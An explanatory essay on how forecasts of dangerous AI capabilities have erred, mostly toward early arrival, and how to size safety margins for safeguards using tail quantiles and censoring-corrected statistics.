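# Early and heavy-tailed errors in AI capability forecasts, and why symmetric safety margins can be too small

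## What is an arrival error, and what must a safety margin cover?

Many safeguards against dangerous AI take months or years to build. Developers need time to train filters that block requests for help with weapons and to secure their computers against model theft, and governments need time to write rules and hire people to enforce them. This work has to start before the dangerous ability exists, so planners rely on a forecast of when it will arrive. Because the forecast can be wrong, they add extra time, called a *safety margin*. How much they need depends on whether AI abilities tend to arrive earlier than people expect and on how large the worst errors are. A common method is to multiply the typical size of an error by one or two, which works if errors follow a bell curve but may leave too little time if they don't.

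### Forecast dates and arrival dates

Planning starts from a *capability threshold*, usually defined as a specific ability at which a model may pose unacceptable risk to society unless somebody adds protections. This definition appears in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, contains several thresholds. One is the point at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

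The *forecast date* F is the date on which a forecaster expects some system to cross the threshold. (A forecaster who gives a whole range of dates with probabilities has to let one of them, usually the middle one, stand for the rest.) The *arrival date* A is the date on which a system does cross it. The *arrival error* is the first minus the second:

$$E = F - A$$

If a capability was forecast for June 2027 and arrived in January 2027, the error is +5 months. If it arrived in September 2027, the error is −3 months. A positive error means the capability arrived earlier than forecast, which is the dangerous direction. The *forecast horizon* is the time between the day the forecast is made and the predicted arrival date.

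Arrival dates are less exact than this arithmetic suggests. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and noted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. The arrival date for such a threshold may be uncertain by months. If the wording also changes between the forecast and the arrival, part of the computed error comes from the new definition rather than from a mistake in the forecast.

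### The planning rule

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the forecast date is December 2028, and the planners want a margin of 10 months. They start 22 months before the forecast date, in February 2027, and finish in February 2028. If the capability arrives in June 2028, the error is 6 months and the safeguard has been ready for 4 months. If it arrives in November 2027, the error is 13 months, and the capability exists for 3 months without the safeguard.

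In general, with building time L and margin m, work starts at F − L − m and ends at F − m. The safeguard comes too late when A falls before F − m, which is the same as saying that F − A is greater than m. So

$$P(\text{miss}) = P(E > m)$$

The *miss probability* is the chance that the error exceeds the margin and the planner is late. A planner who accepts a 5% miss probability needs a margin that only 5% of errors exceed, which is the 95% *quantile* of the error. A 1% miss probability requires the 99% quantile. Both are *tail quantiles* because they describe the far end of the range of errors. This rule doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

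Building time, L, no longer appears in the formula, but it still affects the likely size of the forecast error. The *lead time*, from the start of work to the arrival of the capability, is L + m − E. Planners have to choose the starting date using the forecast they hold that day, so a safeguard that takes longer to build depends on a longer-range forecast, which will probably have a larger error. If L + m already exceeds the forecast horizon, the right starting date has passed. The rule also takes L as known. If construction overruns by D months, the safeguard is late whenever E + D exceeds m, so a margin sized only for forecast error does not allow for ordinary construction delays.

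Late arrivals don't count toward the miss probability. They cost money because a finished safeguard sits idle, but they leave nobody exposed. A statistic that treats early and late errors alike is therefore an odd basis for a margin, even if it is convenient to compute.

### Describing a set of errors

Take ten invented arrival errors, in months:

−5, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 5, 6, 6, 23

Their average, the *bias*, is 3, which means that capabilities came three months earlier than forecast on average. The *standard deviation* measures how far the errors typically lie from their average. To calculate it, we subtract the average from each error, square the results, add them up (576), divide by 9 (one less than the number of errors) and take the square root, which gives 8 months. Because the differences are squared, an error 10 months above the average counts the same as one 10 months below it. Squaring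 also gives large errors great weight, so the 23-month error alone contributes 400 of the 576.

*Skew* is lopsidedness around the average. Six of the ten errors lie a little below 3, three lie a little above, and one lies 20 months above. No error lies nearly that far below, so the set is skewed toward early arrival. People often confuse skew with bias, and a planner who does so will fix the wrong thing. If the forecasters had named every date three months sooner, each error would fall by 3 and the bias would vanish, but the set would be just as lopsided, with a worst surprise of 20 months. A planner can easily correct a known bias by moving the forecast, but the skew remains, and the safety margin has to cover it.

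Quantiles are harder to estimate from a short list. Nine of the ten errors are 6 months or less, so a 6-month margin would have failed once. The 95% quantile lies somewhere between 6 and 23 months, but ten errors are too few to locate it more precisely.

### Where 1.645 and 2.326 come from

The usual way around this is to assume a shape. The *normal distribution* is the symmetrical bell curve, and two numbers fix it completely: its average μ and its standard deviation σ. Subtract μ from a normal error, divide by σ, and the result always follows the same standard curve, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of exceeding some point therefore depends only on how many standard deviations above the average that point lies:

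$$P(E > \mu + z\sigma) = \int_z^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2}\, dt$$

For a 5% miss probability, the margin is μ + 1.645σ, because 5% of the standard normal distribution lies above 1.645. For 1%, it is μ + 2.326σ. The more familiar multiplier, 1.96, leaves 2.5% in each tail, so it suits someone who minds late errors as much as early ones.

| Standard deviations above the average | Chance of a larger error, if normal | Margin for the invented errors (μ = 3, σ = 8) |
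|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 11.0 months |
| 1.645 | 5% | 16.2 months |
| 2 | 2.3% | 19.0 months |
| 2.326 | 1% | 21.6 months |

A *symmetric margin* drops μ and keeps only the multiple of σ, as if early and late errors were equally likely and equally large. For the invented set, this gives a margin of 13.2 months at the 5% level, compared with 16.2 months when μ is included.

All four margins in the table are shorter than the 23-month error. That error is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and under a normal distribution an error at least that large would occur about once in 160 forecasts. A *heavy tail* is a tail in which very large errors are more frequent than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. It's hard to tell from ten errors whether this distribution has one. Even if the true distribution were normal, ten independent draws would include an error that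 large about 6% of the time, so the 23-month error is suspicious but well short of proof. A heavy tail is also different from skew. Adding an error of −17 months to the list, as far below 3 as 23 is above it, would remove most of the skew but leave the extreme errors.

### Margins in current safety frameworks

At least one developer, Anthropic, used to put a number on its margin. Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, testers were supposed to keep a 6× buffer between the scale of training of the model under test and that of a model that might cross a threshold. How many months such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. The current policy has an illustration in which effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 of a year, or just under 10 months. If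 progress were twice as fast, so that scale grew 81-fold in a year, it would last about 5 months. The buffer therefore gives less time when progress speeds up, which is also when forecasts based on the old pace will predict arrival too late.

Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has capability thresholds but no numerical buffer or set lead time. It was still the newest version on the list that Anthropic (2026)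 updated on December 2.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026, the latest Google DeepMind listed as of July) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This amounts to a short-range arrival forecast. Google may lower the thresholds or test more often if the rate of progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, but its description of the process gives neither the buffer's size nor a method for computing it. The framework also allows Google to choose specific protections only once a model reaches the critical level. That is reasonable if nobody can foresee what will be needed, but it leaves no lead time for protections that are slow to build.

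The nearest thing to the planning rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. They must also apply a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, taking into account uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The chapter doesn't combine these two duties, though together they could support a margin based on past arrival errors. Its margin concerns how risky a model is, not how many months early it might arrive, and the chapter gives no formula for either.

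A developer can sometimes hold a model back until its safeguards are ready instead of relying on a margin in months. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, so an early arrival delays the release. In practice, OpenAI began preparing before the threshold was reached, outlining stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High for biology. But holding back a release doesn't help at the framework's higher "Critical" threshold, where safeguards have to work during development, and it has no effect on a rival's model. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most ambitious safety standards alone because, it says, if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments and other outsiders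 can't rely on one company holding back either, since the fastest developer determines their arrival date unless the law intervenes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. A speed limit moves A later instead of moving the start of work earlier.

Outside researchers have called for safety margins more often than they have specified how large they should be. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise "adequate margins of safety" to allow for uncertainty in estimating and reducing risk. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes further by adapting a rule from banking, where regulators make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. A developer must do more safety work, including spending more time and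 getting more independent audits, when a model is powerful, autonomous and widely connected, or when its behavior is brittle under attack. The requirements tighten when capabilities surge. They are based on computing power, hours of expert testing and robustness scores, so a long run of early arrivals would change the requirements only to the extent that it affected those inputs.

Any of these margins would also need a stated risk tolerance, which companies' safety frameworks mostly lack. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Aviation regulators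 can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they have empirical data and well-understood failure modes. AI developers have much less of both, but someone still has to choose between, for example, a 5% and a 1% chance of being late. Even in the invented example, choosing 1% adds more than five months to the lead time.

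## Have AI capabilities arrived earlier than forecast?

To set a margin from past arrival errors, planners need forecasts that have been checked against events. The record of such forecasts for AI is short and starts in 2021. Most of the checked forecasts about test scores and mathematics underestimated progress, some by five years or more. Forecasts made a year ahead by people who follow AI closely were about right, and forecasts about practical use have sometimes been too optimistic.

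### How a predicted score becomes a date

Forecasters seldom name a date for a capability. More often they predict the best score that any AI system will have reached by the end of some year on a *benchmark*, which is a standard set of test questions. Such a forecast still contains a date. The best score so far can't fall, so on day t it is at least s exactly when the arrival date of score s is no later than t:

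$$P(S_t \ge s) = P(A_s \le t)$$

Suppose a forecaster's median score for December 2026 is 32%. The forecaster then sees a 50% chance that a system will have scored at least 32% by that month, so December 2026 is also the median arrival date for that score. If a system reaches 32% in December 2025, the arrival error is +12 months.

Converting an error in points into an error in months works only if the questions stay the same between the forecast and the result, and if we know the date on which a system passed the predicted score. Without that date, a result 20 points above the forecast could mean that a system passed that score two months early or ten months early.

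### School mathematics and the 2022 tournament

From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predicted AI performance, including scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. Both groups' predictions were too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the true results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", among the high scores they had thought very unlikely.

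A larger exercise followed. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

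| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute describes the percentages as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes", which could mean the chance of a result at least as good as the real one or the chance of a result within some range around it. If superforecasters saw only a 9.3% chance of a score at least as high as the real one, the score surprised them badly, but 9.3% for a narrow range of scores may mean very little, because any narrow range gets a small share of the total probability, even in the middle of the forecast. On either reading, the QuALITY result wasn't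 much of a surprise to the experts, who gave it 43.5%. Participants may never have stated either kind of probability. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that on some of the tournament's numerical questions, they gave values for five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. If the benchmark questions had the same form, the institute had to derive the probabilities from those values.

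The Olympiad question is clearer because it also has median dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gives medians of 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the errors are +5 and +10 years on forecasts less than three years old.

In the same tournament, both groups expected too much of climate technology, which suggests that their AI errors don't come from a general habit of underestimating new technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.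 The experts, who had come closer on AI, were further off on both climate questions. This comparison relies on four AI tests, which are not many to judge by.

### Harder mathematics and programming

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts from the panel and other sources. Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, expected more progress than most of its members did, but still underestimated AI performance on the panel's hardest tests.

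One of these was FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. After joining the panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, so AI systems reached his predicted score at least 12 months early. They had also passed the predictions of most other panelists, who expected lower scores than Todd did for the end of 2026. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Todd had expected 97% in 2030, and counts this forecast as more than three years off.

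Another was LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, and puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. The panel's fourth survey (November 20 to December 20, 2025) asked about the benchmark's hard section. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

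This error is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a modest gain in ability can equal five years of predicted progress. The organizers also change the questions over time, which may explain why Todd's figure is higher than the institute's.

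Forecast errors were smaller for a measure whose results change more smoothly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this *time horizon* to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026. It reached that in April, about 8 months early. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and in October still considered that on track.

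Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misinterpreted low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to rise from 2% to 4%, but someone who thinks in percentage points expects it to reach only 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

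### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The largest dated error was in forecasting mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the survey and almost 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

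Few people predicted this. Todd had put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that AI would find it much harder to come up with new ideas than to answer difficult questions with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Still, part of the 28 years reflects who answered and how the question was worded. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of August 2035 from 18 people, with a 27% chance of a date before 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) report that the median expert of 339 gave a 60% chance by 2040, which implies a median date before 2040. Measured from September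 2026, the Metaculus forecast would be about 9 years off and the expert panel's at most 14.

The three questions have slightly different criteria. The panel's version also counts AI that "substantially" assists a human mathematician, which should happen sooner. Metaculus requires the AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years after the proof exists. The date that matters for a safety threshold is when the model gains the ability, because it can be dangerous before its results are published.

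### A one-year survey with mixed results

The forecasts were much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios.

One might expect the participants to overestimate how fast AI will progress. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

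The participants answered eleven questions. For seven of these, about a third also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
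| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
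| OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity rises from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rises from medium to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's risk level for model autonomy rises from low to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI's risk level for persuasion rises from medium to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI removed the category | – |

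The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 13 points too low on OSWorld, but the benchmark's makers replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't fully comparable.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many expected companies to train their models specifically for this test, and expected scores to rise to about 90%, as they had on other tests once progress began. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and doesn't know why the score stopped at 81%. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems, so even their combined score was slightly below the forecast.

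Cybench was the one large miss among the benchmarks, and it tests an ability that safeguards are meant to cover. Some respondents called the test hard and didn't look at how fast scores were rising. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. That expectation was wrong, but outsiders can only forecast published results, and safeguards have to handle a capability even if no one has published it.

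The forecasts also depended heavily on when people answered. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result. Among those who answered after it, only weeks later and for the same target date, the median was about 10% too high.

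If the participants judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of their ranges should contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 ranges (81%) did. That is good, but it rests on only five outcomes, and 80% ranges don't test how well participants judged the 5% or 1% tail. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the result. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

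Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year benchmark forecasts as those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

The clearest case of a dangerous capability arriving earlier than forecast is troubleshooting virology experiments. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to identify and fix problems in laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute then tested models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that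 OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI had probably also reached a second threshold from the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

The virology forecast was at least 56 months too late, counting only to the start of 2030. Under the planning rule, a government that relied on a forecast of January 2030, needed two years to introduce a safeguard and allowed a one-year margin would have started work in January 2027, by which time the capability would have existed for 20 months.

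The experts thought the delay would matter. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with both better protection against misuse of the models and mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders.

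Forecasts erred the other way on how much AI would help people carry out experiments, as opposed to answering questions about them. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks for laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many novices completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling a piece of DNA and producing a virus used in laboratories.

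Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with predictions from 77 people:

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
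| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five successful people in the first group and four in the second. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped a little or hindered a little, but they are enough to rule out the forecast. If AI users had a 27% chance of success, about 20 of them should have finished, and a result as low as four would be extremely unlikely. Models from mid-2025 had not produced a 27% success rate under these conditions, and the trial was too short to show when that rate will arrive. The arrival error for that level is therefore negative, but its size is unknown.

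Superforecasters were the most accurate group in this trial but the least accurate on the AI tests of the 2022 tournament. They gave the lowest forecasts both times. This made them more accurate here, because AI turned out less useful than people expected, and less accurate in the tournament, because AI improved quickly. Their better result in this trial therefore doesn't show that they understand AI's effect on biology particularly well.

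Participants in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise to high during 2025, and it did. A model could reach that level by giving someone with basic training meaningfully better help that enables them to create such a threat. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, met this standard, but Active Site found no significant benefit with models from a few months earlier. The difference may be partly due to newer models and partly to the type of evidence used, since a developer can raise a risk level without waiting for a laboratory trial. A planner who waits for proof of practical help will record a later arrival date than one who relies on test scores.

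### Company leaders, AI 2027 and revenue

Heads of AI companies have most often predicted dates that were too early. In late 2024 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, suggested that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No such system existed then, or by early December 2026. Gizmodo also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". OpenAI's Sam Altman thought that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. Neither of these last two deadlines has passed.

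Todd judges that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for what they expected within six would have worked well. That corresponds to arrival errors of 0 to −12 months. This is a rule of thumb, not a count of every statement, and a remark in an interview may not be the speaker's median date.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes events month by month. Todd cites the project's own estimate that reality has moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts 12 months ahead would take about 13 to 17 months, making it one to five months late. However, the scenario describes what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. Against those medians, the same events would look less late or even early.

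Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It has the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate was around $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year was too high, although the likely result is within Todd's stated range.

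AI's use at work also grew a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The AI Digest survey found that public concern was lower than forecast.

### The errors in months

Errors from forecasts of different lengths are hard to compare, since being a year early means more on a two-year forecast than on a 30-year one. A useful second measure is the share of the forecast horizon that had gone by when the capability arrived. With arrival error E and forecast horizon H, it is

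$$u = 1 - \frac{E}{H}$$

A u of 100% means that the capability arrived on time, 50% that it took half as long as forecast, and 200% that it took twice as long. Experts forecast that Olympiad gold would take about 92 months, and it came 60 months early (an error of +60), so u is about 35%.

The table uses the end of the year for benchmark forecasts, July for the Olympiad, and the middle of 2054 for the Millennium-type problem. Where only a limit on the arrival date is known, the table gives only a limit on the error.

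| Capability and forecasters | Forecast made | Median date | Arrival | Error in months | Share of horizon used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium-type problem, AI researchers | Dec 2024 | about 2054 | Sep 2026, if the solution holds | about +334 | 6% |
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters | Oct 2022 | 2035 | Jul 2025 | +120 | 21% |
| Olympiad gold, experts | Oct 2022 | 2030 | Jul 2025 | +60 | 35% |
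| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) at 33%, experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | Dec 2030 | by Dec 2025 | about +60 | about 2% or less |
| Matching the top virology team, biology experts and forecasters | months before Apr 2025 | after 2030 | by Apr 2025 | at least +56 | under 20% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) at 14%, experts | Nov–Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | by Dec 2025 | about +12 | about 10% or less |
| FrontierMath at 32%, Todd | Aug 2025 or later | Dec 2026 | by Dec 2025 | at least +12 | under 30% |
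| Time horizon of 3 hours, most forecasters | Aug 2025 or later | Dec 2026 | Apr 2026 | +8 | about half or less |
| Cybench at 62% and OSWorld at 60%, AI Digest survey | around Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | during 2025 | between 0 and +12 | under 100% |
| RE-Bench at 1.1 and FrontierMath at 40%, AI Digest survey | around Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | by Dec 2025 | probably close to 0 | probably close to 100% |
| Event 12 months ahead in *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Apr 2026 (most likely date, not median) | 1–5 months later | −1 to −5 | 111–143% |
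| SWE-bench Verified at 88%, AI Digest survey | around Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | after Dec 2025 | below 0 | over 100% |
| AI more intelligent than any single human, Musk | late 2024 | Dec 2025 (not a stated median) | not by early Dec 2026 | below −11 | over 170% |

The rows aren't independent. Two rely on the same Olympiad result, two rely on the same jump in LiveCodeBench Pro scores, and a general speed-up in AI since 2024 would have pushed many of the others in the same direction. The list is also somewhat biased toward early arrivals, because a capability forecast for 2035 can have a known arrival date in 2026 only if it arrived early.

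The capabilities that arrived early mostly involve tasks whose answers a person or computer can check, such as competition mathematics, research proofs, programming problems and virology questions. Those that arrived late include performance on the software test that people expected companies to focus their training on, hands-on help in the laboratory, and the general intelligence Musk predicted. Revenue is an exception among the practical measures because it grew faster than nearly everyone predicted. Dangerous capabilities can fall into either group. Finding weaknesses in software has a checkable result, like the tasks that came early. Making a pathogen also requires manual skill, and the only trial of that in the record showed less progress than forecast.

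The size of the average bias also depends on whose forecasts a planner uses. On the Olympiad question, using the experts' date instead of the superforecasters' would have reduced the error by five years, more than most safety margins would add. A planner who relied on company leaders' forecasts in 2025 would have started early enough for many of the capabilities they described, but would sometimes have paid for a safeguard that went unused for a year.

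## Does the way forecasts are scored exaggerate early arrival?

A capability that is forecast for 2035 and still missing in 2026 has no arrival error yet, so it is usually left out of the record even though it may turn out to be late. Statisticians call this *censoring*, because the observer knows only a limit on the value. If a capability forecast for date F is still missing on scoring date T, it will arrive after T, so its error must be smaller than F − T. A record that leaves out such cases will be skewed toward early arrivals even if the forecasts themselves are not.

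### A hundred milestones scored too soon

Suppose forecasters expect each of 100 milestones in exactly four years, and the real arrivals spread evenly over the next eight. The errors run from +48 to −48 months, average zero and are perfectly symmetric. Someone who averages only the milestones that have arrived will find something else:

| Scored after | Milestones arrived | Their average error |
|---|---|---|
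| 2 years | 25 | +36 months |
| 4 years | 50 | +24 months |
| 6 years | 75 | +12 months |
| 8 years | 100 | 0 |

After two years, every milestone on this list is at least 24 months early. Waiting until the forecast date doesn't fix this, because by then all 50 early milestones but none of the 50 late ones have arrived.

Counting arrivals works better than averaging. The scorer takes a whole *cohort*, meaning every item on a list fixed in advance, and waits until all its forecast dates have passed. If those dates were true medians, about half the items should have arrived. Here 50 of 100 have, which correctly shows no lean. If the forecasters also gave probabilities for earlier dates, the scorer can start sooner by comparing the expected number of arrivals with the actual number.

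A planner can check a safety margin before the forecast date, F. A margin of m months fails if the capability arrives before F − m, so the result is known by then. In the example, the planner can see after two years that a 24-month margin fails for 25 of the 100 milestones. Counting only the milestones that had arrived by then would suggest that the margin always fails.

### Using the milestones that are still missing

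Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution, the *Kaplan–Meier method*, uses each case for as long as somebody has observed it. At every arrival, it takes the milestones that were still missing and under observation just before, works out what share of them remained missing, and multiplies these shares together:

$$R(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

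R(t) is the estimated share that has not yet arrived t months after the forecast, n is the number under observation just before an arrival, and d is the number that arrived at that time.

In an invented example, ten milestones are each forecast to arrive in 48 months, with the forecasts made on different days. Five arrived, after 18, 30, 36, 42 and 54 months. The other five had still not arrived after 24, 34, 45, 60 and 66 months.

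| Month of arrival | Under observation just before | Share still missing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 8 | 0.900 × 7/8 = 0.788 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.788 × 5/6 = 0.656 |
| 42 | 5 | 0.656 × 4/5 = 0.525 |
| 54 | 3 | 0.525 × 2/3 = 0.350 |

The share falls below one half at month 54, so the median error is 48 − 54 = −6 months, or half a year late. The median for the five arrived milestones alone is 36 months, which gives an error of +12 months, or a year early. A 15-month margin would have failed for 40% of the arrived milestones, but the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 21%.

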